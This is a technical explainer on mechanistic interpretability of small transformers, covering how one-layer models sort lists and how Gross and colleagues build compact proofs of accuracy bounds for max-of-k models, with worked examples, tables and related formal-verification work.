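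These models sorted fewer than 1 per cent of lists of 100 numbers. Training them at the same time to find the successor of a given number, and including more lists with repeats, raised this to 92.6 per cent. Training them on a similar counting task made them worse at sorting, even though sorting lists with repeats requires some form of counting. Without any extra task, scaling the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the list's length raised accuracy from 0 to 45.2 per cent.

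### Finding the k-th number with nearly equal attention

Qi and Zhong discovered a second algorithm, which handles repeats and doesn't select a token. They trained a bidirectional model, in which every position can attend to the whole input, with one layer and one head to sort lists of one to ten numbers from 0 to 9. The model outputs the whole sorted list at once, with the $k$-th number at position $k$, counting from 0, so it can't look up the last number written.

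For a list $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$, define

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \min(0,\ a_i - x) + (k + 0.5)\,x.$$

The $k$-th number is the $x$ at which $f_k$ is highest. As $x$ increases, each list number lowers the slope by 1 once $x$ passes it, so the slope at $x$ is $k + 0.5$ minus the count of list numbers below $x$. The slope is positive while at most $k$ numbers lie below $x$ and turns negative when at least $k+1$ do, which happens when $x$ passes the $k$-th number. The extra 0.5 prevents the slope from ever being zero. Repeats need no special treatment, because two copies lower the slope by 2.

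For the list 3, 10, the function takes these values:

| x | Sum of the minimum terms | $f_0(x)$ | $f_1(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | **1.5** | 4.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | −6 | −1.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | −7 | −2 | **8** |
| 11 | −9 | −3.5 | 7.5 |

The function $f_0$ is highest at 3 and $f_1$ is highest at 10, as required. For the median of an odd number of values, the terms proportional to $x$ cancel, since $\min(0, a-x) = \frac12(a - x - |a-x|)$. The rule then reduces to the familiar fact that the median is the value with the smallest total distance to all the numbers.

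An attention head can compute $f_k$ by attending almost equally to each number in the list. The OV circuit turns attention to a number $a$ into output logits that follow $\min(0, a-x)$, up to a multiple of $x$. Attention to a special starting token adds output logits that increase in proportion to $x$. To produce the term $(k+0.5)x$, the ratio of the starting token's attention weight to a list number's weight must increase linearly with the position $k$.

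Qi and Zhong found all these features in the bidirectional model. The curves in its OV table are roughly piecewise linear and peak at the attended number. The model attends almost equally to the numbers 0 to 8, and the relative weight of the starting token grows almost linearly. The number 9 gets less attention, which does no harm because $\min(0, 9-x)$ is zero for every possible output. The only real exception is position 0, where the model attends more to small numbers, so it finds the minimum partly by selection.

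### Causal and bidirectional models compared

Qi and Zhong also trained a causal model, which writes one number at a time, on lists of ten numbers from 0 to 9 with repeats. It seems to have the easier task, because its lists always have the same length and it can use the numbers it has already written. It nevertheless did worse. The hard lists in this table often contain only a few different numbers:

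| Model | Mean loss | Random lists sorted correctly | Hard lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Causal | 0.015 | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| Causal, with the loss clipped at 0.02 | not given | 99.5% | 97.1% |

Each percentage comes from about 4,000 lists. In another million hard lists, Qi and Zhong found two that the bidirectional model got wrong. Given one 0 and seven 9s, it wrote 0, 5, 9, 9 and so on, and given two 8s and eight 9s, it wrote only one 8. The causal model made similar mistakes. It wrote seven 8s for a list of six 8s and four 9s, and an 8 in place of the first 9 for a list of five 1s and five 9s.

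All four errors occur next to the point where the output must switch from one number to another. At these positions the ideal function has a slope of only 0.5 or −0.5 between the two numbers, so a small error in the attention weights or the OV curves can change the answer.

Qi and Zhong think that the causal model mixes the two algorithms. Its attention is nearly equal when both the query and the key are between 0 and 4, but the next-larger pattern remains among the numbers from 5 to 9. That pattern appeared early in training, and the model only partly replaced it later. The next-larger rule may be easier to start learning but harder to apply correctly when numbers repeat. A further experiment supports this explanation. When Qi and Zhong prevented the query from depending on the last number, the causal model reached a loss of about 0.0003 and 100 per cent accuracy. Increasing the vectors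 from 56 entries to 300 also let the causal model sort about 99.9 per cent of lists correctly, and clipping the loss removed the remaining observed errors.

### Precision in place of sharpness

The $k$-th smallest number in a list is an order statistic, and the maximum is the case $k = n-1$. With the second algorithm, a head can find order statistics without sharp attention. Take the list 9, 8, 8, 2, which the blunt copying head got wrong. With equal attention to all four numbers and the right amount on the starting token, $f_3(9) = 22.5$ and $f_3(8) = 22$, so the answer is 9. A head may therefore be sorting or finding the maximum even if its attention map looks nearly uniform.

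The equal-attention method instead needs precise weights. Suppose the largest of $n$ numbers is below the top of the vocabulary, and the weight on the starting token is too high by a factor $c$. Just above the maximum, the slope of $f_{n-1}$ is then $c(n - 0.5) - n$, which has to be negative. For ten numbers, an error of about 5 per cent is enough to make the answer too large. For a thousand numbers, the limit is 0.05 per cent, well below bfloat16's rounding error of up to 0.4 per cent. A copying head doesn't need this precision, because any scaled gap above its threshold works equally well.

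## Proving accuracy without running every input

An accuracy bound is a proved lower limit on the share of all inputs that a model answers correctly. For a max-of-4 model, a bound of 95 per cent guarantees the right answer on at least 95 per cent of the 16,777,216 possible lists. Running the model on every list gives the best possible bound, but this takes too much computing for longer lists. Gross and colleagues found a method that takes much less computing, handles many lists at once and still gives a valid bound.

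### A calculation and a theorem about it

Their proofs have two parts. The first is a calculation that takes a model's weights and returns a number $b$. The second is a theorem that $b$ never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the calculation on a trained model proves that its accuracy is at least $b$. They proved the theorem once, on paper, so each new model needs only a new run of the calculation. A badly trained model gets a low $b$, but the bound is still valid.

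The length of a proof is the number of arithmetic operations this calculation takes. Counting pages would be misleading, because "run the model on every list and count the right answers" is a short instruction that can take an enormous amount of computation. Jason Gross, the paper's lead author, explained in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025) that a short proof is quick to check, however long someone had to study the network first.

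### Brute force

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ lists. This takes about 2⁴⁷ operations by the paper's estimate, and Gross puts the running time at a minute or a minute and a half. The theorem is trivial here because the calculation follows the definition of accuracy, so the bound equals the true accuracy.

Testing only some of the lists still proves a lower bound on the model's accuracy. If the model has answered $N$ lists correctly so far, its accuracy is at least $N/64^4$, even if it fails on all the others. Testing half the lists can therefore prove an accuracy of at most 50 per cent. Without any insight into how the model works, the bound grows in proportion to the computation, so a better proof has to give a higher bound for the same amount of computation.

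For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took.

### The lead of the right answer

Gross told Filan that he starts with a target amount of computation and works out what a proof can check within it. If the computation can grow with the cube of the vocabulary size, the proof can treat every combination of three tokens separately. The three tokens in the cubic proof are the maximum, the last token and one other number from the list.

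Fix the maximum $M$, the last token $q$ and one wrong answer. The lead of the right answer is the output logit for $M$ minus the one for the wrong answer. Using the five tables from the inspection of the trained models, we can write it as

$$\text{lead} = d_q + \sum_{j=1}^{4} w_j\,(u_{t_j} + p_j).$$

Here $u_t$ is the lead that full attention to token $t$ would produce, $p_j$ is the contribution of position $j$, and $d_q$ is the contribution of the direct path. The model answers correctly if the lead is positive for each of the 63 wrong answers.

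The sum is an average weighted by attention, and an average is never below its smallest term. Putting all the weight on the worst token in the list therefore gives a valid lower limit, but one too loose to be useful. If a list contains a 62 and a 63, the worst case is full attention to the 62, which makes the model answer 62. The method cannot certify any list with two different numbers. That leaves only the 64 lists that repeat a single number, so the accuracy it proves is at most 0.0004 per cent.

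The method fails because it ignores the attention scores. Softmax gives the 62 less weight than the 63, and a useful proof has to account for this.

### Replacing mixed lists by pure ones

The cubic proof therefore keeps the softmax and simplifies the lists. A pure list contains at most three different tokens: the maximum, the last token and one smaller number that fills all the remaining places. The list 8, 6, 9, 7 isn't pure, because its remaining places hold two different numbers, 8 and 6. Its pure versions are 8, 8, 9, 7 and 6, 6, 9, 7.

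The lead on a mixed list always lies between the lowest and the highest lead on its pure versions. To see why, leave out $d_q$ and $p_j$ for the moment. After scaling, the attention weight of token $t$ at position $j$ is proportional to $E_t B_j$, where $E_t$ is the exponential of its token score and $B_j$ that of its position score. Let $F$ be the sum of $B_j$ over the places to fill. If the number $t$ fills all of them, the lead is the fraction

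$$\frac{N_t}{D_t} = \frac{N_0 + F E_t u_t}{D_0 + F E_t},$$

where $N_0$ and $D_0$ are the contributions of the maximum and the last token, which are the same for every filler.

In a mixed list, each filler $t$ occupies only a share $\lambda_t$ of $F$, and the shares add up to one. The top of the fraction is then $\sum_t \lambda_t N_t$ and the bottom is $\sum_t \lambda_t D_t$, so

$$\text{lead on the mixed list} = \frac{\sum_t \lambda_t D_t \cdot (N_t/D_t)}{\sum_t \lambda_t D_t}.$$

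This is a weighted average of the leads on the pure lists, with positive weights $\lambda_t D_t$, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. So if the right answer leads on all the pure versions of a list, it also leads on the list itself. Gross and colleagues call this property convexity and prove it by making two places equal at a time.

### The argument on one small list

Take the idealised copying head that scores each number by its own value, with no direct path and no position effects. For the list 8, 6, 9, 7, the most dangerous wrong answer is 8. These are the leads of 9 over 8 for two score scales:

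| List | Lead at a scale of 0.5 | Lead at a scale of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 9, 7 (pure) | −0.083 | 0.141 |
| 6, 6, 9, 7 (pure) | 0.551 | 0.810 |
| 8, 6, 9, 7 (mixed) | 0.179 | 0.407 |

At a scale of 1, the 9 leads on both pure lists. It also leads every other wrong answer on both, so even without the last row, we know the head must be right on the mixed list. The value 0.407 is the average of 0.141 and 0.810, weighted by the two fractions' denominators, 1.871 and 1.235.

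At a scale of 0.5, the two 8s together outweigh the 9, so the head gets the first pure list wrong. It still gets the mixed list right, but the argument can no longer prove it. The method can therefore miss correct answers, though it never counts a wrong answer as correct.

### Order, position and the choice of wrong answer

A trained model also has position scores, so the order of a list affects the attention weights. Apart from the last place, a pure list contains only copies of the maximum and copies of the filler, so its order matters only through the sum of $B_j$ over the places that hold the maximum. As this sum grows, the numerator and denominator of the fraction both change linearly, so the fraction either only rises or only falls. The worst order must therefore put the copies of the maximum either in the places with the lowest position scores or in those with the highest. This leaves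 two orders to check for a pure list of any length, even though one of 20 numbers can have as many as 92,378 orders.

For the position outputs $p_j$, Gross and colleagues do use the crude method of assuming full attention to the worst position. This loosens the bound only slightly because the position outputs are so small. The assumed worst case may not match any real list, since the position with the worst output may get little attention in the order that is worst for the scores.

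Testing every wrong answer for every combination of maximum, last token and filler would take a number of steps proportional to the fourth power of the vocabulary size. Another shortcut reduces this to the third power by finding the worst wrong answer separately for the direct path and for each token. The calculation may then combine a direct path that favours 12 with a filler that favours 40, although a single wrong answer would need the support of both. In the idealised head, this is equivalent to treating all the wrong tokens as if they supported the same answer, so the maximum needs more than half the attention. On the list 8, 8, 9, 7 at a scale of 1, the 9 gets 53.4 per cent and still passes.

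### From pure lists to a bound

The calculation now goes through every maximum $M$, every last token $q$ and every possible number $c$ of places to fill. For each combination it tests all the numbers below $M$ as fillers. If $n$ of them pass, the model is right on every list whose fillers all come from those $n$ numbers. In a list of four there are

$$\binom{3}{c}\, n^c$$

such lists, because the $c$ fillers can occupy any of the first three places. Adding up these counts and dividing by 64⁴ gives the bound.

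Suppose the vocabulary is 0 to 9, the maximum is 9, the last token is 7 and there are two places to fill. Ignoring order, there are nine pure lists to test. At a scale of 1, the idealised head passes all nine tests, which proves that it is right on all 3 × 9² = 243 lists. At a scale of 0.5, it fails the tests with fillers 7 and 8, so the proof must exclude every list that has either as a filler, and it covers only 3 × 7² = 147 lists. The head is actually right on 237 of the 243 lists and fails only when the list contains two 8s or three 7s.

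With 64 tokens and four places, there are 178,816 tests, about one for every 94 lists. Most of the remaining saving in computation comes from multiplying out the model's matrices once, storing the five tables and reusing them. The total computation grows like $v^3 k^2$ for a vocabulary of $v$ tokens and lists of $k$ numbers. The factor $v^3$ comes from the combinations of three tokens, one factor of $k$ comes from the number of places to fill, and the other comes from the softmax over $k$ tokens.

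According to Gross, the only insight the proof requires about the mechanism is that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single token, and everything else counts as error. The proof doesn't depend on scores rising with value or on the query hardly mattering.

### Results for lists of 4 to 20 numbers

Gross and colleagues ran the calculation on 151 models for each length of list. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations between models:

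| Numbers in the list | Vocabulary | Mean accuracy | Mean bound | Operations, brute force | Operations, cubic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 99.92% | 95.3% | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ |
| 5 | 64 | 99.90% | 94.1 ± 1.1% | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ |
| 10 | 64 | 99.88% | 91.4 ± 2.1% | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ |
| 10 | 128 | 99.72% | 88.2 ± 1.2% | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ |
| 20 | 64 | 99.5% | 88.4 ± 4.0% | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ |

For four numbers, the cubic proof needs about a four-millionth of the computation of the brute-force proof, but the accuracy bound it proves is 4.6 percentage points lower. For twenty numbers, it needs about sixteen times as much computation as for four and takes less than two minutes. Unlike the sampled accuracies for the longer lists, the bounds cover every list.

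The bound is lower than the models' accuracy because the proof can't certify some lists that the models mostly get right. In the max-of-4 task, it fails to certify about 790,000 lists, although the average model makes only about 13,400 errors. The hardest filler is usually the number just below the maximum. If that filler failed every test with two or more places to fill, and all other fillers passed, the proof would fail to certify 4.6 per cent of all lists. That is close to the actual difference between accuracy and bound, though the uncertified lists may be distributed differently in the trained models.

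The same effect can explain why the bound falls for longer lists. Suppose the maximum is 63, it appears once, the last token is smaller, and 62 is the only filler that fails. A list of four then has two places left to fill, and discarding every list with a 62 in either place loses 3.1 per cent of the lists. A list of twenty has eighteen such places, and the loss rises to 25 per cent.

### What the theorem covers

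The bound is an average over all lists, each equally likely. It gives no guarantee for a list chosen to make the model fail, since that list may be one without a certificate. The calculation certifies groups of lists separately, so we can adapt the bound to another distribution, such as one in which large maxima are rare, by changing the weight of each group. The new bound may be weak if the lists that the proof discards are more common in that distribution.

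Small changes to the calculation would give other guarantees. Swapping the minima and maxima should give an upper limit on accuracy. The leads can also be used to calculate a limit on the model's average loss, which depends on the probability it assigns to the right answer.

The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but the model and the calculation of the bound $b$ both use 32-bit floating-point numbers. A complete proof would need limits on the rounding error in both the model's accuracy and $b$. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to provide these limits but leave this step to future work. Strictly, they have proved the bound only for a model that computes without rounding, and only up to the rounding error in $b$. In practice, rounding in the model can change an answer only if two output logits are almost equal.

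### Why AI safety researchers want such proofs

Finding the largest of four numbers is a toy task, used to test whether understanding a network's mechanism can replace running the network on every input. For a language model, running every input is impossible. Random tests already give good estimates of average accuracy, but unlike a proof, which has to account for all inputs, they can miss a rare kind of input on which a model behaves very badly.

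Filan objected that a bound on average accuracy doesn't address this concern, because a small share of very bad failures hardly changes the average. Gross replied that the same proof strategy can be used to give particular cases more weight, or to try to show that no failure exists, although the bounds may then be much worse. Even in this small model, the cubic proof is far from excluding every failure, since it leaves 790,000 lists without a certificate.

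Gross's second reason is that an AI system could produce a plausible account of what each part of a network does, and people would find it hard to judge. If the system had to turn its account into a proof, people could grade it by the proof's length and the bound it achieves, which are harder to manipulate than a persuasive description. Gross said the project began as an attempt to get guarantees but shifted towards measuring understanding because proofs about networks turned out to be very hard to get.

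Most other formal work on neural networks proves properties that hold near a single input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about attention, such as which tokens keep the highest weights, for every perturbation within a limited range. Other projects look for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task, and prove that these circuits work as explained. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks circuits that provably agree with the full model over a continuous region of inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automatic solvers to check whether a small circuit matches the decisions of a symbolic program throughout a stated domain, and explicitly doesn't aim to verify arbitrary language models. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both accuracy proofs and provable circuit discovery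 still work only on small models because the techniques are hard to scale.

The main obstacle to extending the cubic proof to larger models is its convexity argument, which depends on the output logits being a weighted average over the tokens of the list. A feed-forward layer or a second attention layer breaks this structure, and the proof would then have to cover how the non-linear steps can interact. The number of operations is a smaller obstacle, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 and lists of 1,000 tokens, $v^3k^2$ is about 10²⁰, far fewer operations than training GPT-3 took.

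Gross told Filan that, to guarantee safe behaviour, it makes more sense to start with proofs about what an AI system produces than with proofs about large models themselves. For a critical task, a model could write a small conventional program, and proving things about that program would be much easier than proving them about the model.

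## Shortening the proof and finding where the bound is lost

The cubic proof checks every combination of a maximum, a last token and one other number. Gross and colleagues also looked for shorter proofs, to find out how far knowledge of the mechanism can replace calculation. They tried 100 variants of a sub-cubic proof, whose computation grows only with the square of the vocabulary size. Such a proof can't check each combination separately, so it relies on general facts, such as larger tokens getting higher scores. Where these facts don't determine a value, the proof assumes the worst possible one.

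### Ignoring numbers well below the maximum

For a given maximum and last token, the sub-cubic proof uses a distance $h$ and tests all numbers at least $h$ below the maximum together, instead of one at a time. It combines the highest attention score among them with the most harmful OV entries among them, even if these belong to different tokens. If the maximum still has the highest logit, the proof certifies every list with that maximum and last token whose smaller numbers are all at least $h$ below the maximum. It does not certify lists that contain a smaller number closer to the maximum than $h$.

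A larger $h$ makes the test easier to pass but covers fewer lists. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, the share it covers is almost exactly $((65-h)/64)^4$. The table also shows the attention that three numbers at exactly this distance would take from the maximum in an idealised head with the trained models' average step of 1.236:

| Distance h | Attention on the three smaller numbers | Share of lists covered |
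|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 100% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 93.9% |
| 3 | 6.9% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 82.5% |
| 6 | 0.18% | 72.2% |
| 7 | 0.05% | 67.5% |

The best sub-cubic proof gives an average bound of 70.2 per cent. If it used the same distance everywhere, that would correspond to an $h$ between 6 and 7. This is only a rough guide to the loss, because the actual proof can use a different distance for each combination, and some combinations may fail at every distance. Hardly any attention leaks at such distances, so most of the loss must come from the proof's allowances for parts of the model that aren't examined closely.

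### The mean plus difference trick

One such part is the direct path. When nearly all the attention is on the maximum, the right answer's lead over a wrong one is the sum of two terms. The head's term depends on the maximum and the wrong answer, and the direct path's term depends mainly on the last token and the wrong answer. For each pair of last token and maximum, the proof needs the smallest lead over any wrong answer. Trying every wrong answer for every pair would take 64³, or 262,144, additions.

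A cheap alternative is to find the smallest term in each table separately and add the two. This small example has two last tokens (P and Q), two maxima (M and N) and three wrong answers:

| Contribution to the lead over | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path, last token P | −5 | 1 | 2 |
| Direct path, last token Q | −3 | −1 | 6 |
| Average of the two rows above | −4 | 0 | 4 |
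| Head, maximum M | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Head, maximum N | 10 | 5 | 3 |

For last token P and maximum M, the separate minima are −5 and 2, which add up to −3. The −5 comes from wrong answer A and the 2 from wrong answer C, so no single wrong answer has both. The true smallest lead is 4.

The direct path varies much more from one answer to another than from one last token to another. The mean plus difference trick therefore moves its average over the last tokens into the head's table, where the proof can still match it to the right answer. Only the differences from the average remain for separate treatment. If $f(x,y)$ is the direct path's term, $g(y,z)$ the head's term and $\bar f(y)$ the average of $f$ over the last tokens, then

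$$\min_y\,[f(x,y) + g(y,z)] \;\ge\; \min_y\,[f(x,y) - \bar f(y)] + \min_y\,[\bar f(y) + g(y,z)].$$

For P and M, the differences from the average are −1, 1 and −2, with a minimum of −2. The head's row plus the average is 5, 6 and 6, with a minimum of 5. The limit is therefore 3:

| Last token, maximum | True smallest lead | Separate minima | Mean plus difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, M | 4 | −3 | 3 |
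| P, N | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| Q, M | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Q, N | 4 | 0 | 4 |

With separate minima the proof can't certify any of the four pairs, and with the trick it certifies all of them.

Gross and colleagues state the trick for finding the single smallest lead over all combinations. It isn't needed for that, because taking the worst last token and the worst maximum for each wrong answer gives the exact result with as little computation. The trick helps when every pair needs its own limit, as in the sub-cubic proof. Without it, the average bound falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

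### Rank one plus a bounded error

The table of token scores is the product of four matrices: the query-side embeddings, the query matrix, the key matrix and the key-side embeddings. Multiplying them out takes a number of steps proportional to $v^2 d$ for $v$ tokens and vectors of $d$ entries. A singular value decomposition of the table can be computed from the four matrices without multiplying them out, in about $vd^2$ steps. With 50,000 tokens and vectors of 1,000 entries, that would be a fiftieth as many steps.

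The proof keeps the largest component, in which scores rise with the key token, and treats everything else as error. If the error can change the difference between two scores in the same row by at most $e$, then every score gap is at least the rank-one gap minus $e$. Based on the singular values alone, the second component could change a scaled gap by up to 3.3, or 2.7 average steps. Offsetting this would require raising $h$ by about 3. Raising it from 6 to 9, for example, would reduce the share of lists covered from 72 to 59 per cent.

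The max row difference trick gives a tighter limit without multiplying out the matrices. Only score differences within a row matter, so the trick bounds those directly. For a row vector $a$ and a matrix $B$,

$$\max_{i,j}\,[(aB)_i - (aB)_j] \;\le\; \sum_k |a_k| \max_{i,j}\,(B_{ki} - B_{kj}).$$

In words, we find the spread of each row of $B$, multiply it by the size of the matching entry of $a$, and add up the results. Take

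$$a = (2, -1), \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The product is (2, 5, −1), which has a spread of 6. The rows of $B$ have spreads of 3 and 5, so the limit is $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 5 = 11$. The limit is too high because it assumes that both rows contribute their largest possible difference in the same pair of columns. But it takes less computation than the full product. For a 64 × 32 matrix times a 32 × 64 matrix, the full product takes 131,072 multiplications, while the limit takes 2,048, plus one pass through the second matrix to find the spreads. The trick also works for products of more than two matrices and can be combined with the mean plus difference trick.

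With a rank-one QK circuit, the average bound is 67.5 per cent, only 2.7 points below the best sub-cubic proof. A version that relies on the singular value decomposition alone reaches 28.4 per cent. In a model this small, the approximation increases the estimated number of operations from about 2²¹ to 2²². It would save computation only with larger vocabularies.

### Bounds and unexplained dimensions

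These are the average bounds for the main types of proof:

| Proof | Lists of 4 | Lists of 20 | Unexplained dimensions, lists of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | not feasible | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 88.4% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 56.1% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean plus difference | 34.9% | 48.6% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank QK circuit | 67.5% | 54.7% | 2¹² |
| Low-rank QK circuit and direct path | 61.0% | 52.6% | 2¹³ |
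| Quadratic QK circuit | 31.6% | 32.2% | 2¹² |
| Quadratic QK circuit and direct path | 28.3% | 32.1% | 2¹³ |

The quadratic versions replace each of the matrices behind the score table with an approximation before combining them.

The last column, unexplained dimensionality, measures how much of the model a proof treats as a black box. It is the number of free parameters needed to describe the model's behaviour once we accept the proof's assumptions about its structure. Brute force uses no such assumptions, so the description takes 64 output logits for each of the 64⁴ lists, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof assumes the split into five tables, which have 12,800 entries in total, or about 2¹⁴.

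Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter, a correlation Gross and colleagues call suggestive. Much of the correlation comes from the large differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic proofs. The sub-cubic proofs in the table all have between 2¹² and 2¹³ unexplained dimensions and take between 2²¹ and 2²² operations, ranges too narrow to show much of a trend.

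The accuracy of the explanation matters as well as its brevity. For proofs that treat the QK circuit as rank one, Gross and colleagues compared each model's bound with the ratio of the circuit's first two singular values, which is higher when the score table is closer to rank one. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the bound is about two percentage points higher for each increase of 100 in the ratio, and the ratio explains 41 per cent of the variance in the bound between models. For longer lists and a larger vocabulary, it explains between 22 and 42 per cent.

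Among proofs of the same type, a more faithful explanation tightens the bound, but across all the proofs together, those that use more understanding tend to have worse bounds. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, and it arises because the proofs that use the most understanding also compress the model most.

### How small errors combine

The quadratic proofs give such weak bounds because they don't account for how the errors in the four matrices interact. Suppose we approximate each matrix and know only the size of the error in each entry. Each entry in the product of the four error matrices is then a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If the signs are random, most of these terms cancel, and the sum is typically about $\sqrt{32{,}768} \approx 181$ times the size of one term. A proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for the case where they all agree, so its bound is 32,768 times the size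 of one term, or about 181 times the typical sum.

In the trained models, an error spread evenly over the score table would change a scaled score by only about 0.04. Multiplying by 181 raises this to roughly 7, more than five times the average step between neighbouring numbers. Gross and colleagues found that the limit can exceed the actual error by orders of magnitude and leave a trivial bound on accuracy. Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors mostly cancel, but the proof is meant to avoid that calculation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors do not build up.

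When the proof uses only the singular value decomposition for the direct path, the bound almost vanishes, averaging 0.000338 per cent, or about 57 of the 16,777,216 lists. There are 64 lists of four identical numbers, and the models copy about seven of the smallest numbers badly. The proof therefore seems to certify only lists that repeat a number the model copies well.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty for explanations that divide a network into steps. If each step disagrees with the network on at most 5 per cent of inputs, ten steps together can disagree on up to half of them. With twenty steps the limit reaches 100 per cent, so it no longer rules anything out. Palumbo and colleagues therefore test the steps in combination as well as one by one, and estimate the rate of disagreement from test inputs with a confidence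 interval. This is feasible for larger models, but it gives statistical evidence rather than the proof that Gross and colleagues wanted.

The OV circuit was hard to compress for a different reason. Copying needs a strong diagonal, which no low-rank table approximates well, and nobody has explained how the trained models represent 64 tokens in 32 dimensions. Gross and colleagues could not bound the OV table efficiently without multiplying it out, so the computation for even their quadratic proofs includes a term of order $v^2 d$ for this circuit.

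### Counting how rare the failures are

All these proofs discard a whole group of lists if they can't rule out failure for one of its extreme members. For example, a list of nineteen 62s and one 63 can make a copying head fail, but random lists almost never look like this. Because such lists are rare, a probabilistic bound can put an upper limit on the share of lists that could fail, without discarding the whole group.

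Fix the maximum $M$, the last token and one wrong answer. Let $E_t$ and $B_j$ again be the exponentials of the token and position scores. Let $c_t$ be the lead of the wrong answer over $M$ under full attention to token $t$, including the direct path and the worst position output. Softmax divides everything by the same positive number, which can't change the sign of the total. The model can therefore prefer the wrong answer only if

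$$\sum_j B_j E_{t_j} c_{t_j} \ge 0.$$

Each token at each position adds a fixed amount to this sum. If we write a list as a vector of zeros and ones, the condition is linear in that vector, so the possible failures lie in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary.

Counting the lists in a half-space exactly is hard, but the Chernoff bound limits their number. For any positive $\lambda$, the exponential of $\lambda$ times the sum is at least 1 whenever the sum is at least 0, and it is never negative. Its average over all lists is therefore at least the probability of failure. If we fix the places that hold the maximum and the last token, the other places are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

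$$P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \prod_j \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\lambda B_j E_{t_j} c_{t_j}\right)\right].$$

Any positive $\lambda$ gives a valid limit, so a computer can search for the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest limit. Adding up the limits for all wrong answers covers every way of failing.

Take an idealised copying head with a step of 1.5, and lists of twenty numbers with a single 63 and a small last token. The 63 outweighs $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$ copies of 62, so the head fails if at least five of the other eighteen numbers are 62. It can't fail in any other way, since even eighteen 61s don't outweigh the 63. With $\lambda = 3$, the limit is

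$$e^{-3 \times 4.48}\left(1 + \frac{e^3 - 1}{63}\right)^{18} \approx 0.00017.$$

The bound of 0.017 per cent is more than twenty times the true failure rate, which is about 0.0007 per cent. It is still far better than the bound from the cubic proof, which discards 25 per cent of these lists because 62 fails as a filler.

This tightness depends on the lists being random. The probabilistic limit fails if an adversary picks the list or if the numbers in it depend on one another, whereas the cubic proof certifies particular groups of lists however the inputs are chosen. The probabilistic limit also helps less with short lists, where we can check the dangerous cases one by one. It doesn't shorten the calculation either, because it needs an average over all tokens for each combination of maximum, last token and wrong answer, so the work grows with the fourth power of the vocabulary size. And because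 it starts from the finished tables, it doesn't address errors in the matrices.

### Proofs for other small networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied compact proofs to networks with one hidden layer that combine two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. From their explanation of the mechanism, they build an idealised version of each trained network. The idealised network is symmetrical, so the right answer leads by the same margin for every input, and a single run finds that margin. The proof then puts an upper bound on how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones, and certifies an input if the margin exceeds this bound.

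Across 100 trained networks, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The bound was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, but zero for about half. Many of the networks with a zero bound did not fit the explanation, for instance because a vector that should have been constant varied between neurons. For the 55 networks without such known deviations, the average bound was 91.7 per cent.

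An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of zero for all 100, although its observations about individual neurons were correct. It didn't constrain how the neurons combine tightly enough, so the worst case it allowed eliminated the entire margin. Wu and colleagues caution that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may have been looser than necessary.

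*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) is about models that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number. Earlier explanations of these models left the feed-forward layer as a black box. According to Wu and colleagues, the paper interprets the layer as performing numerical integration and uses this to bound the model's error in linear time. The error is the difference between a sum and an integral, so a proof can calculate how large it gets.

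Both results ease the error problem, but only where someone has found the structure behind the error. The group-operation proof also compares two networks with a single hidden layer, so it has no long chain of approximations to control.

### Estimating accuracy instead of bounding it

Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case. If we assume that errors are independent unless we know otherwise, they mostly cancel, and the factor of 181 disappears. The result is then an estimate of the accuracy, which may be too high, rather than a guaranteed lower bound.

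Gabriel Wu's estimator for the max-of-10 model works this way and takes about three seconds. Wu checked its estimates by running models on 10,000 random lists, which gives a standard error of at most half a percentage point. The estimator is less accurate on noisy models, where its estimates are 2.5 points too high on average.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* aims to outperform random sampling, which is hard to do. In its matching sampling principle, ARC conjectures that, for any amount of computation, some method that reasons from a network's structure estimates its behaviour at least as accurately as sampling does. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, describes a move to theoretical work on simple feed-forward networks with random weights.

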